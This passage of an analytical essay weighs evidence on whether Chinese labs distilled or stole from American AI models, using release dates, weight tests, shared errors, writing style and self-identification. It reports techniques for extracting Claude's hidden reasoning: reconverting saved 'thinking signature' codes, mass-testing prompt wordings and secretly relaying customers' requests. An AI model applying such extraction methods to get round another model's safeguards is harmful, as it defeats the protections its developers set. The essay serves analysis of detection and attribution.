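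### How much of the progress comes from secrets?

If secret methods had put the American labs ahead, it would be hard to see how several rivals could get close without them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models. They estimated how scores rise with the computing power used in training, how much all developers improve over time at the same computing power, and how far each company does better or worse than that trend. They attributed the remaining differences in scores to the individual models.

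At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, shared progress and company-specific techniques mattered much more, because they greatly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The same company could also train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40, which is odd if its success rests on a secret method that it applies every time.

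This suggests a thief would gain less from OpenAI's methods than from its chips. But the Chinese labs have fewer chips and are just below the frontier, where methods matter more. The models in the study also date from October 2022 to March 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), so the study covers DeepSeek's first success and almost none of the later ones.

More fundamentally, the study cannot distinguish a lab's own skill from hidden help, because it measures a company's advantage as whatever computing power and shared progress do not explain. A company that got good results from little computing power by secretly training on Claude's answers would look unusually efficient.

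### What do the Chinese labs get from one another?

The Chinese labs openly learn a great deal from one another. When Moonshot designed Kimi K2 in 2025, it took over most of the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. ChinaTalk's *Kimi* quotes the Moonshot engineer Liu Shaowei as saying that the company had tested many alternatives and found none that truly beat V3. The changes were fairly modest. For example, both models contain many small networks called experts and use only eight for each token, but K2 selects from 384 and V3 from 256.

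Other labs' designs have spread in the same way. *LeanSparse* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 among the models trained to read only selected parts of a long text. Using a published design could still take work, though. Nine months after Moonshot published MoBA with its code, Xiao, Guo and colleagues wrote in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) that the method's design principles were still "poorly understood". They found that smaller blocks should work better, but had to write new software to make them run efficiently.

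People and money also connect the labs. Researchers from Peking University worked on NSA and researchers from Tsinghua worked on MoBA. Many of Moonshot's founding team studied at Tsinghua, where Z.ai began. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google Brain and Meta. The R1 paper marks at least five contributors as having left DeepSeek. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan have invested in Moonshot, their competitor.

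K2's success is therefore not fully independent of DeepSeek's, so five successful Chinese labs are weaker evidence that anyone could have done it than five independent labs would be. A lab that copies an architecture gets its design choices but none of the data behind the original model. Weights and outputs do pass on what a model has learned, so even if DeepSeek trained V3 on the outputs of American models, a company that later trained on R1's answers could truthfully say it had used only public material.

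A cleaner experiment would be to pre-train a model only on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and its answers began to spread across the web, and then apply the R1-Zero method without showing the model any other model's reasoning. Ai2 has published most of what is needed, and the experiment would cost a few million dollars at Olmo 3's prices. If the AIME score still rose from around 15% to nearly 80%, outputs from American models would not have been necessary for the first reasoning models. If the score stalled, the text from OpenAI's models on the web would look much more important than DeepSeek's paper suggests.

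## Does the order of events fit a hidden source?

Nobody has run that experiment, but dates provide an easier test. If a lab finished a model before it could have seen an American model's answers, those answers did not help build the model. Dates can only rule a source out, though, because a lab may have had the answers in time and still learned nothing from them.

### Could Claude Fable 5 have taught Kimi K3?

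Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of building it by distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert also thinks that Fable came too late. China's Commerce Ministry made a broader version of the argument, citing the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET).

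Xian's starting date is wrong. Fable 5 first reached the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a related model with tighter restrictions. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*). So 37 days separate the two releases, but customers could use Fable on only about 18 of them.

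Eighteen days is long enough to collect the data. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. If Moonshot had sent all its requests to Fable during those eighteen days, it would have had about 4.5 million answers by the launch, several times the million or so prompts in a typical fine-tuning dataset. Moonshot, which had raised $2 billion in May, could also have afforded them. Fortune puts Fable's price at $50 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each would have cost between $500,000 and $1.25 million at full price.

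Using the data takes longer. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model, lists the stages of its training. After pre-training and fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make nine expert versions, which differ in subject and in how much effort they put into an answer. It then trained a single model to learn from all nine. (This is also distillation, but the teachers were Moonshot's own.)

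Fable cannot have influenced much of K3's pre-training. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. If Moonshot trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the total is 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need 54 days. Even without post-training, Moonshot would have had to start in May, before Fable was public.

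Moonshot is also unlikely to have used Fable's answers in the main round of fine-tuning, because it would then have had to make the nine experts and combine them within a few weeks. An openly acknowledged case took much longer. The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, which came out on 15 July. Five and a half months is a maximum, because the company may have started late. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, or had Fable grade K3's answers near the end of reinforcement learning, and either might have improved a nearly finished model.

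The evidence that has emerged since July is contradictory. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but gave no volume or dates. But two days later Anthropic said it had found Moonshot secretly passing Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, the vast majority to Claude Opus, the tier below Fable. Anthropic describes only one attempt to distil Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's safeguards hindered it.

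Anthropic had good reason to publicise any large-scale distillation of its best public model, so it probably did not see any. The agencies may have had other evidence. Both accounts may also be partly right. According to foxxelabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model*, Fable redirected to Opus 4.8 requests that looked like distillation, starting the day it launched. Moonshot could therefore have sent requests to Fable and received answers from Opus, though nobody has confirmed this.

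K3 could be as good as it is without having copied Fable. On the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use at the time, K3 scored 57.1, between Opus 4.8 at 55.7 and Fable at 59.9. On Epoch's index it is below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 also beat Fable by 42% to 35% on SWE-Marathon, a programming benchmark, and it is unlikely to have learned to do that by copying Fable.

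So Fable was at most a minor teacher. But Xian's reply doesn't rule out that Moonshot distilled Opus, which was available much earlier. In its February disclosure, Anthropic had already described a later phase of Moonshot's campaign that aimed to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and further behind in pre-training than in post-training, which seems about right. A lab with too few chips and plenty of answers from American models would probably build a model like that.

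### Which American models could have taught DeepSeek?

The agencies also name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and later updated both. The table compares the agencies' list with release dates from Epoch AI.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek release after it |
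|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025 | Original V3 or May update of R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | March update of V3, 28 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 25 March 2025 | May update of R1, 64 days later |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | 14 April 2025 | May update of R1, 44 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 17 April 2025 | May update of R1, 41 days later |
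| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | May update of R1, 6 days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 43 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 14 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 63 days later |

(OpenAI never released a GPT-4 Mini or a GPT-4 Nano. The agencies presumably mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4.1 nano.)

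Nine of the twelve models came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the models that made DeepSeek famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' own period, which runs only to mid-2025, because it came out at the end of September. The most charitable reading is that the agencies used "V3" and "R1" as names for whole families of models, including V3.1 and V3.2. Most of the list is then possible, but it is evidence about the later updates.

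The two or three models that remain do not explain R1 very well. Training on GPT-4o's outputs could have made the original V3 considerably better at answering ordinary questions. But GPT-4o solved only 12% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 78% for R1-Zero, so DeepSeek could not have got R1-Zero's ability to solve them by imitating GPT-4o. The obvious model to imitate would have been o1, which is not on the list.

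If the list is right about the later models, DeepSeek trained on outputs from stronger American models after R1 than before it. Yet in Epoch's data, DeepSeek's best score rose by about 5 points between January and December 2025, while the best American score rose by about 11. DeepSeek might have fallen even further behind without the American outputs.

The dates fit a hidden source better for DeepSeek's recent work. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges with DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, and DeepSeek released its latest V4 Pro on 13 August. The July count is about eighty times the February count, which had made DeepSeek look like a very light user of Claude. Comparisons based on the February count are therefore little help in judging how much the August model depended on distillation.

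Some of Anthropic's other figures raise the same problem as the agencies' list. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 in a campaign that targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch AI dates Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026 and the first Qwen 3.5 model in its data to 16 February. The exchanges that Anthropic counted began on 22 April, after the main Qwen 3.6 releases. They could have helped Qwen 3.7, but distilling Claude into Qwen 3.5 would have required earlier exchanges that Anthropic has not counted publicly.

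Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a similar case. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, they began no earlier than 15 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so nearly all of the exchanges must have come too late to help train it. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. That was early enough for GLM-5.2 but not for GLM-5.1, which had brought Z.ai near the frontier two weeks before. A large count of exchanges is therefore evidence about a particular model only if they took place early enough to be used in training it.

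### What happened when American companies closed access?

If Chinese labs need the outputs of American models, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen after American companies cut off access, whereas it should change little if public knowledge is enough. If a Chinese lab matches a model that only an American company and its partners can use, that model's outputs are an unlikely explanation, but stolen weights or methods remain plausible.

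The clearest test is o1, because OpenAI hid its full reasoning from the start. Users could try early versions in September 2024, and about four months later DeepSeek and Moonshot had comparable models. Epoch AI dates the finished o1 to 17 December 2024, only 34 days before DeepSeek's R1. So the labs did not need a large supply of o1's reasoning to take this step, though they could still see its final answers, which would have helped somewhat.

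Hiding Claude's reasoning also did not fully stop other labs from obtaining it. By 2026 Claude was returning a reference code, called a "thinking signature", in place of its raw reasoning. Anthropic found that Moonshot had saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. DeepSeek did the same. Another lab tried over twelve thousand differently worded requests to find ones that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then used those on a larger scale.

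In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. The gap was about 3 points in late July, 4 points in early November and 9 points by the end of that month. Almost all of the November rise came from the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's rule, so the wider gap is weak evidence that the labs needed Claude, even though the timing fits. The rule also didn't really cut the labs off. The agencies date the campaigns by Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun to late 2025, and all three allegedly used Claude, so the gap in those months can't show how the labs would do without it.

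The restricted release of Mythos closed off access more effectively. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Noqta, and let only selected partners use it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Until Fable came out on 9 June, no Chinese model scored much above 152 on Epoch's index, about 11 points below Fable. If a Chinese model had reached Fable's level in May, that would have been a strong reason to suspect theft. None did, which is weak evidence that Mythos was not stolen, since a thief might need months to use the weights or might prefer to keep them secret.

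Most closures have been too short to show up in the scores. Suppose that losing American outputs would slow a lab's progress by a third. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a lab that had kept pace would start falling behind by about 4.7 points a year (14 ÷ 3). It would take about five months to fall 2 points behind, and Epoch's margin of error is at least 2 points. The two and a half weeks without Fable in June could not have produced a visible effect.

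We might learn more by comparing labs that depend on outside data with labs that do not. The newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects), whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, argues that independent start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because they lack good data. Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance can get data from their other businesses. China also has no real equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to produce training data, and a researcher told the visitors that Chinese vendors' work had been poor. The newsletter predicts that closing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt the start-ups most.

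This prediction has held up only in part. The two labs that reportedly slowed down after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards this autumn, Moonshot and Z.ai, are both start-ups. But the newsletter also argued that Anthropic would already have named the big companies' labs if it had caught them distilling. Anthropic has since named Alibaba, with the largest campaign of all, and Xiaomi, so having a rich parent company evidently does not stop a lab from distilling Claude.

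### How has the gap changed over time?

SCSP estimated the gap by eye from Epoch's chart and got about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Adding other dates from Epoch's data makes the picture less simple. (The figures come from several versions of the index, so they may be off by a point or two.)

| Date | Release that changed the picture | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
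| September 2023 | none | about 26 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 3 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | about 9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 8 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 11 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

The gap jumps by about five points whenever one side releases a major model, so it can appear to grow or shrink depending on which two dates are compared. Its size also looks different in points than in months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points since January between the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months, but the average delay they measured was only four, because the leaders had recently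 been improving faster than that.

The gap began its long fall from 26 points to 3 well before the distillation campaigns that the agencies date from "at least late 2024". Undetected distillation could have started earlier, but a simpler explanation is that American progress was slow while new Chinese companies were learning to do what others had already done. The best American score in Epoch's data rose only from about 126 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024. After reasoning models arrived, the frontier began to rise more than twice as fast.

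Chips are the most serious complication. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking ten months later, so the leading Chinese labs were training at about the same scale throughout 2025. OpenAI may have used about sixteen times as much for GPT-5, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Limited access to chips could therefore have widened the gap in 2025 even if the Chinese labs' access to American models' outputs had not changed.

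However, more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch estimates that xAI used almost ninety times as much for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same. But chips also limit how many experiments a lab can run and how much reinforcement learning it can do, and these estimates don't fully account for either.

The sharp narrowing in July 2026 has the same two possible causes. Most open-weight models had stayed at around a trillion weights, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, but Moonshot made K3 almost three times as large, which takes a lot of chips. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House alleged Moonshot had used Nvidia chips improperly and distilled Fable. Moonshot was also sending Claude about 250,000 requests a day in the months around the launch.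 Because the lab had more computing power and more of Claude's answers at the same time, we can't tell from the rise in its score which mattered more.

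## Do the models carry marks of a shared source?

Two labs can reach similar scores without copying, so a model's mistakes and odd habits can be better evidence of its training data than its scores are.

### Why do shared mistakes matter?

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon used student plagiarism to illustrate reasoning from a coincidence to a common cause. If two essays contain the same odd misspelling, that suggests copying. The same correct conclusion in both is weak evidence of it, since both students went to the same lectures.

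Editors of ancient texts have relied on this idea since the nineteenth century. They work out which manuscripts descend from which by comparing errors, and set aside the correct readings because any careful scribe would preserve them. In a medieval manuscript of Epictetus's *Discourses*, now in Oxford, a stain has made some words on one page illegible. All the other known manuscripts omit those words, so they must descend from the stained one. Editors give little weight to mistakes that scribes often make independently, such as skipping from one word to the same word a line further down.

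American courts have reasoned the same way. In the 1940s, the author of a chemistry textbook and the publisher of a directory of building contractors each sued a competitor for copying. Similar contents proved little, since the textbooks covered the same chemistry and the directories listed the same firms. But the competitors had also repeated the originals' errors, and the courts found that they had copied.

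The immunologist Edward Max applied these cases to genetics in 1986. Animals carry the broken remains of genes that once worked, and two species with the same damage probably inherited it from a common ancestor. People cannot make vitamin C, for example, because one of the necessary genes is broken, and monkeys and other apes have the same broken gene. Guinea pigs can't make vitamin C either, but their gene broke separately and in largely different places. So it isn't enough that two species have the same defect. The details of the damage have to match too. (The measurements in the Chinese document about the W-88 warhead were good evidence for the same reason.)

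An AI lab would leave different amounts of evidence depending on what it took. If it copied another model's weights, the two models would contain much the same numbers. If it trained on another model's outputs, its own model might pick up some of that model's style, or even call itself by that model's name, but there are other ways a model can acquire both habits. A stolen idea might leave no mark, because the lab would write its own code and use its own data.

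### Did any lab copy the weights?

Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately should have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently.

A network contains thousands of computing units, and their order is arbitrary. If we shuffle the units together with their connections, the model works exactly as before. Two unrelated models should therefore match no better in their actual order than in a shuffled one. If one model descends from the other, unit 500 in the descendant will still resemble unit 500 in the original. For unrelated models, the actual order would give a closer match than all of 999 random shuffles only one time in 1,000.

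The paper reports results for all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. The tests identified every related pair, and they still worked after a developer had trained one of the models on a lot more text. Another version of the test can detect a stolen model even if the thief disguises it or changes its architecture, and can find individual copied components. Shared training data do not trigger the basic test, so it gives much clearer evidence of a shared source than comparing models' answers does.

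Outsiders can't compare the weights of Kimi or GLM with Claude's, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. Anthropic can, because Moonshot and Z.ai have published theirs, and it would have strong reason to announce a match. It has announced none, which is fairly good evidence that neither lab released a copy of Claude. But comparing weights would not reveal whether a lab had privately trained its own model on the outputs of a stolen copy of Claude, because the new model would have different weights.

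The labs' designs also differ, for example in model size and in how the models skip parts of a long text. These differences are evidence against a single stolen design but not against shared training data, because networks with quite different designs can learn from the same million answers.

### Do separately built models make the same mistakes?

The models often carry marks of a shared source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

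Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture, but also if they were more accurate. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and a good model is more likely to give one of those than an obviously wrong one. Such mistakes are like the scribes' common slips. So if Kimi K3 and Claude make many of the same mistakes, we would first have to check whether two equally good but unrelated models would do the same.

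Shared public training data can also make models resemble each other. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested a fingerprint on 32 models with documented relationships. The fingerprint is computed from how a model handles the tokens in its vocabulary. Some of the models shared their training data and recipe but no weights. An additional group came from three organisations that trained on the same public collection of text. More closely related models had more similar fingerprints, and the fingerprints remained informative across different organisations and designs. A similar fingerprint may therefore mean only that two labs trained on the same public text.

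Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) became well known for reporting that many models, asked for a metaphor about time, gave just two kinds of answer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the answers and found that they did not fall into two groups.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the comparison behind the broader finding. The original paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and an answer about something else. When they used a stricter comparison, much of the similarity disappeared, but some remained. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. Any finding that Chinese and American models answer alike needs the same kind of stricter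 comparison.

### Can a test identify the teacher?

The most direct approach is to compare a student model's answers with those of several possible teachers. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried this on small models trained to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. Shared words and phrases did not reliably identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns worked better, because students tended to put nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same order as their teachers.

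In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much better results by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in such tests.) They gave both versions some text written by each possible teacher and measured the "loss", which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. Here is an example with invented numbers.

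| Text written by | Loss of earlier version | Loss of later version | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Claude is the likelier teacher, because the later version's loss fell much more on Claude's text than on GPT's. Its loss is still lower on GPT's text, but that text was already easier to predict for the earlier version.

Rawat and colleagues trained small models on the answers of three known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. Their method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using loss alone did no better than guessing for one teacher and failed completely for the other two. As few as 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. They also tested the method on seven real models that other developers had openly trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It identified the right teacher from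 ten candidates for all seven.

The method needs the teacher model's reasoning, which is a serious weakness here. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning, so only they could run the test properly on a Chinese model.

The test is also much better at picking the teacher from a list of candidates than at telling whether a model had a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues' first threshold for deciding that second question was right in 65 of 76 cases with their own student models, but in only 15 of 28 with the real models, barely better than chance. A new threshold, fitted to other students of R1, was right in 26 of 28. So the test works well when investigators already have known students of the suspected teacher to calibrate it on.

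When they applied it to R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top among possible teachers, along with an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. They also used a test specific to o1, which uses unusual typographic characters so often that students trained on its answers use them too. R1 scored 0.937 on this test, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for students they had trained on o1's answers and at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1.

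A score so far above those of the known students is hard to interpret. DeepSeek may have used far more of o1's text than the thousand or so examples those students saw. The score may also be too high because the comparison model, the earlier DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is much smaller and weaker than R1. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. If the signal is real, it points to a teacher that is not on the US agencies' list for DeepSeek.

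We cannot tell from a resemblance between two models who copied whom, or whether both developers copied a third model. The method's top suspects for gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model, were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. OpenAI probably did not learn to build reasoning models from DeepSeek, and Rawat and colleagues suggest that all three models may instead be connected through o1. Another reason for caution is that they had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss and had to use GPT-2, which is far older.

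One less surprising result is that R1 was clearly the best match for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, two months after R1. Alibaba could have used R1's outputs openly, in which case one Chinese lab would have learned from another.

### Whose style do the newest models have?

The best evidence on the 2026 models comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They had 34 models from 11 labs each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. Then they showed the texts one at a time to other language models and asked which model had written each. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right lab for at least about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. On the other eight labs' texts, Fable was right 35% of the time and the other two less often.

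All three detectors misattributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of those by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and by MiniMax-M3 to GPT. They made the same mistake with Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In that case, Musk has admitted in testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

At least some of this could have an innocent explanation. Fable 5.2's training data end in June 2026, after Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 came out but before K3 did in July. It correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6. A detector that wasn't trained on K3's writing may guess the well-known model whose writing is most similar, and that alone could change its answer from "Moonshot" to "Claude" from one release to the next.

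Desai and colleagues examined the detectors' reasons to see whether this was happening. When the detectors attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, they usually mentioned few of the traits that set Claude apart, so they were probably guessing. In texts by K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three detectors identified the same dry wit as in Claude's. Opus also identified endings that return to the opening, and Argon identified Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. These traits were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts, even after removing the dense style that most recent models share.

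So K3 probably does write more like Claude than earlier Kimi models did, but the resemblance isn't complete. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested several models in situations where lying would be advantageous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88% of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", while K3 did so in 11%. K3 used long dashes in 95% of its answers, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, and Sonnet used none. The post used hand-picked markers and compared K3 with only one Claude model. K3 could easily tell stories like Claude without sharing Sonnet's verbal tics.

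The models' writing styles do not match what we know about how much each lab took. In Anthropic's counts, Alibaba had by far the most exchanges with Claude, yet the detectors attributed most of Qwen3.8 Max's texts to GPT. MiniMax also used Claude heavily, but M3's texts show little or no sign of Claude's style. A likely reason is that the labs mainly wanted help with programming and agentic work, which need not change how a model writes a short story. So a lab could have taken a great deal from Claude without its model writing like Claude.

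If all the labs had relied mainly on one hidden source, we would also expect their models to resemble the same American model. On this evidence they resemble at least two, and so does one of the American models.

A comparison of reasoning styles points in a similar direction. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 continued in the style of Claude's and GPT's unpublished reasoning more readily than the other open-weight models it examined did. However, none could practically reproduce that reasoning word for word from the problem alone. Joachim Schaeffer, who worked on the study, said in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that "there's no proof", but that the results were consistent with distillation.

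### Why does Kimi say it is Claude?

Soon after Kimi K3 came out, users reported that it had introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* checked this on 17 July by asking K3 directly in ten separate runs with no other instructions. K3 gave its name as Kimi six times and as Claude four times. With only ten runs, the true rate of Claude answers could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

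Three days later, K3 did not call itself Claude once in 40 runs. Even if the true rate had been only 15%, the chance of that would be about 1 in 700, so Moonshot had very probably changed something. A developer can remove this mark in a weekend, so a model that gives the right name may just have had a more careful developer.

The post also describes tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He asked a Qwen model and a GPT model the same questions 48 times each, and neither claimed to be Claude. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came from a single wording of the question.

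Greenblatt's most interesting finding is that when he wrote the beginning of K3's answer for it, K3 gave its version as one of Claude's dated technical names, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never use these names for themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned this from ordinary conversations with Claude. Moonshot may have trained it on records that label each answer with the model's name. But programmers also write these names into their code, and a lot of that code is public, so K3 could have learned them there.

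How much a wrong name means depends on how often models give one. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. But each model answered 320 times, and a model that gets its name wrong once in 350 answers on average would have a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 320. The median model gave a wrong name in under 1% of its answers, and the rate for all models together was about 8%.

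A smaller survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found the highest rates in DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (77%), Kimi K2.5 (39%) and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash (27%). The agencies accuse all three developers of distillation. Mercury 2, from an American start-up, was next at 23%.

It also matters whether a model always gives the same wrong name. Perceptron Mk1 gave the wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different names, so it seems not to have learned a consistent identity. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. This consistency is much better evidence that Moonshot's training data contained a lot of Claude's writing.

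But Claude Opus 4.8 also gets its name wrong, and only in Chinese. One of the Claude models in the larger survey introduced itself in Chinese as Qwen, and one said in Russian that it was DeepSeek-V3. Web text is a likelier source of these errors than distillation of Chinese models by Anthropic, because Chinese web pages contain many chatbot answers, including a lot from DeepSeek and Qwen. Similarly, soon after ChatGPT appeared, almost any new model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. *STEMMA* (2026), which tried to confuse models about their identity, found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are also the names a model will have encountered most often in training.

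Lambert prefers the simpler explanation for the Chinese models. He argues that a model learns to reproduce recurring phrases during supervised fine-tuning, including "I'm Claude" if the examples came from Claude. He thinks the examples must have included Claude's reasoning, because the final answers alone would probably not have had this effect.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* suggests that a model can pick up another model's identity even from training data that never names it. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, removed every answer that mentioned a model or a lab, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The fine-tuned models often began to call themselves GPT or Claude anyway. Apparently a model that writes like Claude can infer from the rest of its training data that it is Claude.

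This makes the mark harder to remove, since a lab that carefully replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" in its training data might still produce a model that calls itself Claude. It also makes the mark less specific, because text in Claude's style could have the same effect whether Moonshot got it through false accounts, from public web pages or from another lab's model. Models that misidentified themselves used to name ChatGPT most often, so many developers now train their models not to do this, and a model that never claims to be ChatGPT may still have learned a lot from it.

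K3's use of the name is therefore fairly good evidence that it was trained on a lot of text by or about Claude. Anthropic's account records are much better evidence of how Moonshot got that text.

### What could a planted marker prove?

None of these marks was put there on purpose, so we have to estimate how often they would appear without copying. Publishers of maps and directories solved this problem long ago by inventing a few entries. The American telephone company Rural did this in its directory. In 1983 a competitor, Feist, published a larger directory, in which 1,309 of the 46,878 listings were identical to Rural's. Feist could have gathered 1,305 of these by asking the same people for their numbers, but the other four were Rural's inventions and could only have come from Rural.

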